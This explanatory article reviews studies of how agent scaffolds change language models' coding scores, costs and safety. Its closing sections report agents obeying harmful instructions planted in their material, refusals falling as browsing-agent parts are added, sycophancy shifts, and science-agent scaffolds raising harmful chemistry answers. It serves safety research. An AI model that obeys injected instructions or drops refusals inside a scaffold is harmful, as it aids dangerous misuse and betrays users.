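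Suppose a researcher runs one model twice in the same scaffold on 50 tasks, and 6 outcomes change. That 12% is close to the rate for reruns on Liu and Han's hard tasks. Each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. If five tasks go from failed to solved and one goes from solved to failed, a first-run score of 42% (21 tasks) would rise to 50% (25 tasks).

| How the six changes divide | Difference in score | Probability |
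|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 points | 31% |
| 4 and 2 | 4 points | 47% |
| 5 and 1 | 8 points | 19% |
| 6 and 0 | 12 points | 3% |

Two runs with nothing changed between them therefore differ by at least 8 points 22% of the time. If the researcher had labelled the runs "Goose" and "OpenCode", the difference would have looked like a scaffold effect. Comparing three scaffolds also gives three comparisons per model, which makes at least one such difference more likely.

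Testing on more tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks twice with each scaffold. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-swe-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024), but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

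Small studies also miss real effects. Liu and Han calculate that a study of 45 tasks with one run per scaffold would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Small studies can still detect very large effects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models on 58 chains of coding tasks, with one attempt per model-scaffold pairing. No model scored higher in another scaffold than in mini-swe-agent. One model scored 15.5 points lower in a scaffold called pi, and another scored 17.2 points lower in the OpenHands SDK. Both confidence intervals exclude zero.

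### Similar scores at different prices

Scaffolds can differ much more in cost than in success rate. When Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, each attempt cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. The model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

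A scaffold's token use depends partly on how much text it sends at every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens, which would fill four-fifths of Lewis's smallest context window, while mini-swe-agent's take up about 800. The number of steps also matters, because each step sends the growing history again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per attempt in mini-swe-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so mini-swe-agent used the most tokens despite being the lightest scaffold.

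*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also reports that the effect of changing scaffold depends on the model, based on 642 tasks and three scaffolds. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds.

Vats and Golev report a far larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The Goose figure is suspiciously low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 13,000 tokens per attempt by this count, or roughly 730 for each of 18 turns. The per-turn figure is smaller than mini-swe-agent's instructions alone, even though Goose also loads a list of the project's files. The count probably leaves out text that Goose sends repeatedly, and Vats and Golev say token accounting may contribute to the difference. OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK differed by less than a factor of two.

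### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that it often does, at least for long tasks and models of similar strength. Its main evidence is an experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per model-scaffold pairing. The minimal scaffold doesn't compress the history or retry failed calls. The improved scaffold does both, and the full scaffold also checks each step and can return to an earlier state.

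| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The paper calculates the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, which averages 18.5, and of each scaffold's scores across models, which averages 2.4. Changing the scaffold therefore accounts for 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model.

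This ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were compared. The researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and designed scaffolds ranging from bare to fully equipped. Chance also affects the ratio. If a rerun changes 7% to 13% of outcomes, three identical models would show an average variance of about 1.2 to 2.2 in this design. Most of the measured variance of 2.4 across models could therefore be noise, and dividing by such a small, uncertain number makes the ratio unreliable. The experiment still shows that a bare scaffold can lower a good model's score by 8 to 13 points.

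The same calculation on the *Claw-SWE-Bench* scores gives the opposite result: models account for about 3.5 times as much variance as scaffolds. This doesn't refute the thesis, because those three models differ considerably in strength. Liu and Han's hard tasks allow a fairer test, because four of their models (two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview) had similar scores, solving an average of 19 to 24 of the 45 tasks. Even among these four, the variance between models is about twice the variance between scaffolds. According to the position paper, such a result from comparable models on long tasks would count against its thesis. With only 45 tasks, though, noise makes up a good part of both variances.

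Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach a conclusion closer to the paper's, using public data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. After adjusting for the benchmark and the price of each run, they find that the choice of scaffold explains more of the remaining variation than the model does. But stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for price removes some of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds were also specialised for a single benchmark, and the study compared them with only one general-purpose scaffold.

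So the thesis holds for some sets of models and scaffolds and fails for others. The variance across models depends on how different the chosen models are, the same is true of scaffolds, and there is no agreed way to choose a representative set of either.

### Better for every model, or better for one?

A large spread between scaffolds may only mean that some scaffolds are better for every model. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Hermes Agent scored highest and GenericAgent lowest with all three models. The scaffolds in the position paper also rank in the same order for all three of its models. Lewis tried the shortening configuration on three more open models without adjusting its rules, and all three solved more tasks with it when the window was smallest.

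Evidence that a model fits a particular scaffold has to come from an interaction, meaning that the scaffold's effect on scores depends on the model. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, nanobot scored 5.8 points below ZeroClaw with Qwen but 3.5 points above it with DeepSeek. Each score comes from three runs of 350 tasks, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. However, such interactions account for only about 5% of the variance in the table.

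Reversed model rankings are weaker evidence than they seem when the models' scores are close. The position paper counts six reversals in nine comparisons, the most its design allows. But three identical models would produce 4.5 reversals on average by chance, and some of the paper's six depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found a much clearer interaction. They ran four models in four scaffolds, with four attempts at each task. These are two of the models on the same 45 hard SWE-bench tasks:

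| Average success | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 36.1% |

MiniMax scored far above DeepSeek in OpenCode and slightly below it in Codex. Between OpenCode and Codex, MiniMax's score fell by 32.2 points while DeepSeek's rose by 3.9. The difference between those two changes is too large to be chance, although DeepSeek's lead in Codex could be.

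How well a scaffold suits a model evidently also depends on the task. MiniMax doesn't always work badly with Codex: on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, it scored 87.0% in Codex and 21.0% in OpenCode. All four models did best in Codex on that benchmark.

Interactions between a model and a scaffold can be hard to explain. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode but only about 12 in Codex and in Pi. The other two models tested on ClawMark scored between 52 and 63 in Codex and Pi. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi sometimes planned an action in its reasoning, then ended its response without writing the tool call. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi, 6.75% in Codex, and none in OpenCode. But the affected attempts scored hardly lower than the others in the same scaffold, so the missing calls can't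 explain Kimi's low scores.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared five models on three scaffolds, using 139 questions that require research and reading files. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect every model equally (p < 0.0001). The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, but the lower-scoring scaffold also had different tools, and the figure excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault.

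Two of the scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them is cleaner. One writes a plan and then carries it out, while the other divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored about 84% to 85% in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% in the plan-first scaffold, clearly below its score in the other. Gundlach and colleagues also found that switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one on GAIA helped some models and hurt others, whereas a specialised scaffold for ScienceAgentBench helped models fairly uniformly.

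At least one interaction between model and scaffold probably has nothing to do with training. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent on the hard tasks.

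An engineer could fix the length problem by changing a setting, without retraining the model. To attribute an interaction to training, researchers have to vary the training scaffold, as Peng and colleagues did, or at least know what it was. If the developer doesn't disclose the training scaffold, the closest substitute is to compare the developer's native scaffold with neutral ones.

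## Do models work best in their developer's own scaffold?

Leading developers rarely disclose which scaffolds they train their models in, but a company that ships its own scaffold has probably trained its models on at least some of that scaffold's tools. If that training fits a model closely to the scaffold, the model should do worse in a neutral one. Most comparisons on coding tasks find little or no clear difference between a developer's own scaffold and a neutral one. The gaps are larger when the other scaffold offers only a shell or gives the model less information, but training is only one possible reason for them.

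### What developers say about their tools

OpenAI says it trains models on a particular editing tool, apply_patch. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes the company's prompting guide, which recommends OpenAI's exact version of the tool because "the model has been trained to excel at this diff format". OpenAI also says that updating to its tools is a major way to improve performance, and it describes GPT-5.3-Codex as optimised for coding "in Codex or similar environments".

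The guide documents four core tools for other scaffolds to implement, including apply_patch, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Official Codex Prompting Guide*.

Anthropic provides different versions of its text editor tool for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7 and the Claude 4 models. The Claude 4 version has no undo command. Anthropic tells developers to always use the version that matches the model, and does not guarantee that older versions work with newer models. A developer who upgrades the model but not the tool could therefore create a mismatch, although the warning may concern software compatibility as much as how the models were trained.

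These statements explain why switching scaffolds might hurt a model's performance. But a model trained on one format may still handle others well, so the size of the effect has to be measured in tests.

### Native and neutral scaffolds on 80 tasks

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK, and both models in deepagents, a neutral scaffold that accepts models from many providers. The models were unlikely to have seen the 256 available tasks in training, because 179 came from four private codebases at Arjmandi's organisation and 77 were programming-contest problems published after the models' documented training cutoffs.

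Arjmandi first ran each of the two models once in its native scaffold on all 256 tasks. The main test used 80 of those tasks: the 24 on which the models' results differed, 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Each pairing of model and scaffold then attempted these 80 tasks twice.

| Tasks solved | Native | Neutral | Native lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
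| Opus 4.8, all 80 tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 tasks | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 | |

Neither average differs clearly from zero, but the intervals are wide. Opus 4.8 could score anywhere from ten points lower to seven points higher in its native scaffold. The test does rule out an average loss on these tasks as large as the 25 to 39 points Peng and colleagues measured when they moved a small fine-tuned model between scaffolds.

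The average for Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. It did better in the neutral scaffold on repository tasks and better in the native one on contest problems, and the two nearly cancel out:

61/80 × (−9.0) + 19/80 × 23.7 ≈ −1.2 points

Arjmandi anticipated in the plan that a native advantage might depend on the type of task, but chose this particular division after seeing the results. When Arjmandi randomly shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels among the tasks, only about 0.3% of shuffles produced a contrast this large. That figure doesn't account for other ways of dividing the tasks, and the contest result depends on just 19 problems. The repository result is more consistent, since Opus 4.8 scored 4 to 16 points lower in its native scaffold on all three codebases. If training had fitted the model to its scaffold in a general way, an advantage should have appeared in repository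 work.

The neutral scaffold was slower. Arjmandi stopped any run that reached 20 minutes and graded the changes the agent had made by then. Opus 4.8 reached this limit in 32 of 160 runs in the neutral scaffold, compared with one in the native scaffold. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct fix. Some of the other 21 might have succeeded with more time, so the limit may have hidden an advantage for the neutral scaffold.

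Both models also made more tool calls in the neutral scaffold than in their developer's own. The median was 90.5 compared with 44.5 for Opus 4.8, and 75 compared with 51.5 for GPT-5.5. Unfamiliar tools or a less efficient scaffold could explain the extra calls. At list prices, each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the neutral scaffold for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much for GPT-5.5. It is uncertain whether the neutral scaffold really cost more for Opus 4.8, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage records.

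### METR's tests with its own scaffolds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, usually runs models in its own scaffolds, and sceptics have asked whether this makes the models look weaker than they are. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this with two models. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

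METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly a tie. Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours METR's scaffold but is not statistically significant.

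These comparisons were demanding because each native scaffold was compared with whichever of METR's scaffolds seems to suit the model better. Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

The native scaffolds may also have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively, while METR's tasks have no human user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help. METR also tested Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex, though METR doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation for Claude Code's result, since quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 barely changed the result. Earlier tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in native scaffolds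 had not shown major improvements either.

### Do stronger models depend less on their own scaffold?

The finance-software company Ramp compared native scaffolds with a generic one that offers only bash, the standard command-line shell. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reanalysed the results for 13 models. The blogger compared each model's change in score with its rating on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. These are the three largest losses and the three smallest, one of which is a gain:

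| Model | Index | Native | Bash only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, higher-rated models tended to lose less. The rating accounts for about 30% of the variation between models, and the trend is just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.051). With so few models, one or two unusual results could create or remove the trend.

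The results for these six models could also mean that the developer matters more than the model's strength. The two OpenAI models are at one end of the table and the two Anthropic models are at the other. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra lost exactly the same amount, though Terra's rating is twice as high. Terra isn't weak on these tasks, since its native score beat that of Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder has almost the same rating as Terra and lost hardly anything. OpenAI's models might do worse without the patch tool they trained on, or Codex might be a better scaffold than Claude Code for these tasks.

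A bash-only scaffold is also a poor neutral baseline, because it tests skill with the shell. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, varying one component of a simple scaffold at a time. Ready-made tools helped models that were weaker at bash, while models good at bash did well without them, at much lower cost. If stronger models are usually better at bash, they would lose less in Ramp's comparison whatever scaffold they had trained in. They may also have trained in bash-only scaffolds, in which case the generic one was similar to what they had trained in.

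Comparisons with Cursor, a coding product that runs models from several companies, are no clearer. In *Harness as a Service*, Cleary reran a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 77% in Claude Code and 93% in Cursor. With the newer Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the gap between the native scaffold and Cursor was at most half a point. This fits the idea that better models depend less on the scaffold. But *Aftermarket Harnesses*, by Tunguz, cites tests by Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor. GPT-5.5 was tested in the same two products both times, yet the gap was at most half a point in one case and 25.7 points in the other, which suggests that much of this difference came from the tasks or the test setup.

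Office work shows the opposite trend. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests agents in simulated workplaces, with and without written instructions for the work, and compares native scaffolds with OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant.

| Model and native scaffold | Native lead without instructions | Native lead with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2 points | 2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10 points | 5 points |
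| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 17 points | 1 point |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 29 points | 6 points |

Without instructions, the native scaffold helped Opus more than Sonnet and helped the lightweight Gemini model least, perhaps partly because a weak model's score has less room to fall. With instructions, most of the advantage disappeared. *ClawsBench* attributes the original advantage to information that native scaffolds supply implicitly, such as built-in tool definitions. This explanation is probably right, though instructions can also correct a habit from training, as one sentence about merged tools did for Qwen3-4B.

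Stronger models may therefore depend less on their own scaffold when coding in a shell, where Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 did well without their native tools, but the evidence doesn't support this as a general rule.

### What "native" can reveal about training

Companies also fit scaffolds to finished models, so even a large advantage in the developer's own scaffold would not prove that training had fitted the model to it. OpenAI built its recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex from the default prompt for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then improved it using internal tests of correctness, tool use and other qualities. Such tuning can raise a model's score in its developer's scaffold without changing the model's weights.

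If a model performs no better in its developer's own scaffold, that result is also hard to interpret. The developer may have trained the model in many scaffolds, including public ones, so the supposedly neutral scaffold may be one it was trained in. Or the developer's scaffold may be worse for models in general, and training may have made up the difference.

Other companies' models can serve as a comparison. These are Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5 and three such models on their larger set of tasks:

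| Claude Code's lead, in points | Over mini-swe-agent | Over OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 |
| Average of the three other models | −0.5 | +3.5 |

Subtracting the other models' average from the result for Opus 5.5 gives its native scaffold an advantage of 2.5 points over mini-swe-agent and a disadvantage of 1.7 points against OpenCode. The second figure is misleading because Qwen3.8-27B had trouble with cut-off responses in OpenCode. Without that model, the disadvantage is close to zero.

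So Opus 5.5 shows at most a small advantage in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. Even that may come from how the models were connected, since Opus 5.5 used Anthropic's own interface while the other models went through a compatibility layer. Opus 5.5 also solved more than 93% of these tasks in every scaffold, which leaves little room for a difference. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

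Some models score higher in a competitor's scaffold. In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, Kimi K3 solved 56.7% of tasks in Kimi Code, its native scaffold, 63.3% in Claude Code and 66.7% in Codex. Each configuration had only 30 trials, so the three-task gap between Kimi Code and Codex could easily be chance.

A comparison with the same model before its agent training would be more direct. Researchers can make this comparison with open models, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have the earlier versions of Claude and GPT.

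## Is a model less safe in a different scaffold?

A model is sometimes less safe in a different scaffold, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model, the scaffold and what counts as unsafe. In one comparison on everyday tasks, agents broke safety rules about equally often in all five scaffolds. In another, on harmful chemistry requests, a scaffold raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 72%. In every case, the researchers don't know which scaffold the developer used in training, so they can't tell how much of a change comes from a mismatch with training.

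### Adding an agent's parts one at a time

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of why a model that refuses harmful requests as a chatbot accepts some of them as an agent. The researchers added the parts of a web-browsing agent, taken from OpenHands, to GPT-4o one at a time and sent the model ten harmful requests, three times each. Their main measure was clear refusal, meaning that the model declined and took no action.

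| What GPT-4o had | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 100% (30 of 30) |
| The user's goal repeated in the system prompt | 93.3% (28) |
| The same, plus browser actions to choose one step at a time | 73.3% (22) |
| The same, plus a running history of actions and web pages | 53.3% (16) |

The first drop is only two runs and could be chance. The whole drop, from 30 refusals to 16, is much too large to be chance, though ten requests give only limited support for a general claim.

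The parts also affected each other. Choosing actions one step at a time made no difference when the goal appeared only in the user's message, but it lowered refusals when the goal was also in the system prompt, so the table doesn't show a fixed effect for each part. The full agent also reworded the user's request before acting on it, which can make the request sound milder. Turning off the rewording raised clear refusals from 53.3% to about 67%.

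Chiang and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse requests in the user's message, so a harmful goal in the system prompt is unfamiliar to them. This would be a mismatch between training and use, but they didn't test the idea and couldn't see how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o.

These tests used imitation websites. On real ones, clear refusals fell to 10%, but the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful task also fell, from 33.3% to 3.3%, because it struggled to navigate real pages. Today's agents are far better at using websites, so incompetence is less likely to stop them from completing harmful tasks.

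By the end of 2025, it was widely accepted that a model's safety training does not fully carry over when it becomes an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reached this conclusion after reviewing 274 papers. Researchers then began to compare agents with one another. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry out harmful instructions planted in the material they work on. GLM-5.2 did so in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw scaffold, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes therefore made GLM-5.2 safer, but it made DeepSeek-V4-Pro less safe, raising its rate from 54.0% to 65.4%.

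### Six models in three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, is a larger and more controlled experiment, which Gringras revised in October 2026. Six models answered the same questions directly and in three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data. The questions came from four benchmarks, each with its own definition of a safe answer:

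- BBQ asks about short passages that invite a stereotype. The safe answer is the one the passage supports, which is often that nobody can tell.
- TruthfulQA offers a true answer alongside common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy questions begin with a user's description of themselves and their opinions. The safe answer is the one that doesn't simply agree with the user.
- XSTest and OR-Bench mix 125 unsafe requests with 375 harmless ones that sound unsafe. The model should refuse the first group and help with the second.

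The ReAct scaffold was the same kind of simple loop as in METR's tests, and it gave the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold split each question into smaller ones, answered them in separate calls to the model, and combined the results in a final call.

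| Safe answers | Direct use | Change in ReAct, in points | Change with a critic | Change in map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
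| All answers | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy because a different version of the model had answered those questions. Over all answers, ReAct and the critic stayed within two points of direct use, a margin Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, but map-reduce still lowered measured safety by 5.6 points when Gringras excluded that model.

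The critic's average effect is small because larger effects in opposite directions cancel out. The critic raised the score on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points and on sycophancy by 2.1. On the BBQ passages that state the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic is instructed to look for bias, which probably pushed the models towards saying that the answer can't be known, even when the passage stated it.

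A further experiment supports this reading. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only how strongly the instructions warned about bias. With mild instructions, BBQ scores moved by less than four points. With the strongest, all six models' scores fell, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. When the passage stated the answer, models said 31.6% of the time that it couldn't be determined, compared with 9.4% in direct use. But strong warnings about misconceptions improved all six models' scores on TruthfulQA. On BBQ, then, the wording of the scaffold's prompts mattered more than the extra calls.

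### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Most of the decline under map-reduce was on TruthfulQA, where the share of true answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. This seems largely due to how the scaffold passes text around.

In an invented question in the style of BBQ, a passage mentions two job applicants, aged 25 and 70, one of whom forgot a password. The model is asked who forgot it and must choose between "the younger applicant", "the older applicant" and "can't be determined". In direct use, the prompt includes all three options, and the last is a reminder that the passage doesn't identify the applicant. In map-reduce, a first call splits the task and might produce the sub-question "Which applicant is more likely to forget a password?" The call that answers this sub-question gets neither the options nor the rest of the task, so it may well name the older applicant. The final call gets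 both the options and that answer, and may choose the option that matches.

Gringras recorded the input to each call for 150 questions. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step. When the sub-questions were answered, the options appeared in none of the 150 first calls, 3 of 148 second calls and 5 of 125 third calls.

If the missing options cause the drop, putting them back should undo it. Gringras tested this on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA by adding the options to every sub-question, with an instruction to consider them.

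| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, the scaffold reduced the number of safe answers by 173, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or 60%. The added instruction may have helped too, so the 60% doesn't measure the effect of the options alone. A smaller comparison points the same way. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a LangChain version that includes the original question in every call.

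Developers who use such a scaffold for multiple-choice decisions would see a real loss. But for Opus 4.6 at least, they could remove nearly all of it by passing on the full question, without retraining the model.

### When a new format looks like a new model

Removing the answer options from a multiple-choice question doesn't in itself make a model answer less safely. Gringras gave five models the same questions, once as multiple choice and once as open questions.

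| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, for comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

All three safety scores were higher with open-ended questions, so the problem with map-reduce seems to come from mixing formats, with open-ended answers in the intermediate steps and a forced choice at the end.

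The question format can also change which model looks safer. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored better than Opus 4.6 when the questions had answer options (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus 4.6 scored better without them (75.0% to 60.0%). A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each model's difference between formats may come from the scoring. A researcher who tested one model with options in a chat window and without them in an agent could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the scaffold.

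Scoring alone can also create apparent differences between scaffolds. Gringras first detected refusals by searching for keywords, then, as planned, used a language model to judge the same answers. The keyword method had created, reversed or overstated four of five findings from the exploratory analysis. For example, it flagged leaked information in 39.3% of the scaffolds' intermediate calls, while the judge found it in 4.4%. An agent's answer often contains long passages of reasoning, which a keyword search can mistake for partial compliance. Gringras also traced an apparent 48-point gap on a set of factual questions to a bug in the program that read the answers.

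### Opposite movements on the same questions

On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but the average was a poor guide to how individual models changed. Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions the models wrote. Some mention the user's politics, values or opinions, which carries the pressure to agree into the intermediate calls. Opus 4.6 included such details for 50.4% of questions and Llama 4 for 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when it included them and 46.0% when it didn't. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Leaving the user's opinions out of the sub-questions may therefore make a model less likely to agree with them, although the final call still includes everything.

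This explanation of why the two models diverged is plausible, but it came from a search done after the results were known. Models may mention the user's politics mostly on political questions, and they may flatter more on those questions in any scaffold.

The study found that the type of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The same cancelling out affects the scaffold figure, because a scaffold that moves two models by almost equal amounts in opposite directions adds almost nothing to it.

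### Harmful requests to science agents

None of the questions in *Safety Under Scaffolding* involves doing anything outside the conversation, and only 125 of them ask for something harmful. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) focused on harmful requests. They put four GPT models into five scaffolds for chemistry and biomedical research and tested them with 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more dangerous, without disguising the purpose. They sent each request three times, and this table counts a request if at least one of the three answers was harmful.

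| Requests that got a harmful answer | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request accounts for two percentage points, so differences of two or four points mean little. The increases for GPT-5.2 in ChemToolAgent, Biomni and DrugAgent are much larger. STELLA did not raise the rate of harmful answers for any model, and no scaffold raised it for GPT-6-Luna. Counting each answer separately, instead of taking the worst of three, gives lower rates but the same pattern. For GPT-5.2, 1.3% of answers were harmful without a scaffold, compared with 50.0% in DrugAgent.

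GPT-6-Luna's rate of harmful answers held steady at 4%, but its explicit refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7% in DrugAgent, much as they fell for the other three models. Its answers there rarely met the judges' standard for harm, perhaps because they were incomplete or wrong. Koc and colleagues, whose benchmark is described next, found GPT-6-Luna the weakest of 19 models. If its answers are harmless because it is weak at chemistry, a more capable model that refuses as rarely would be dangerous.

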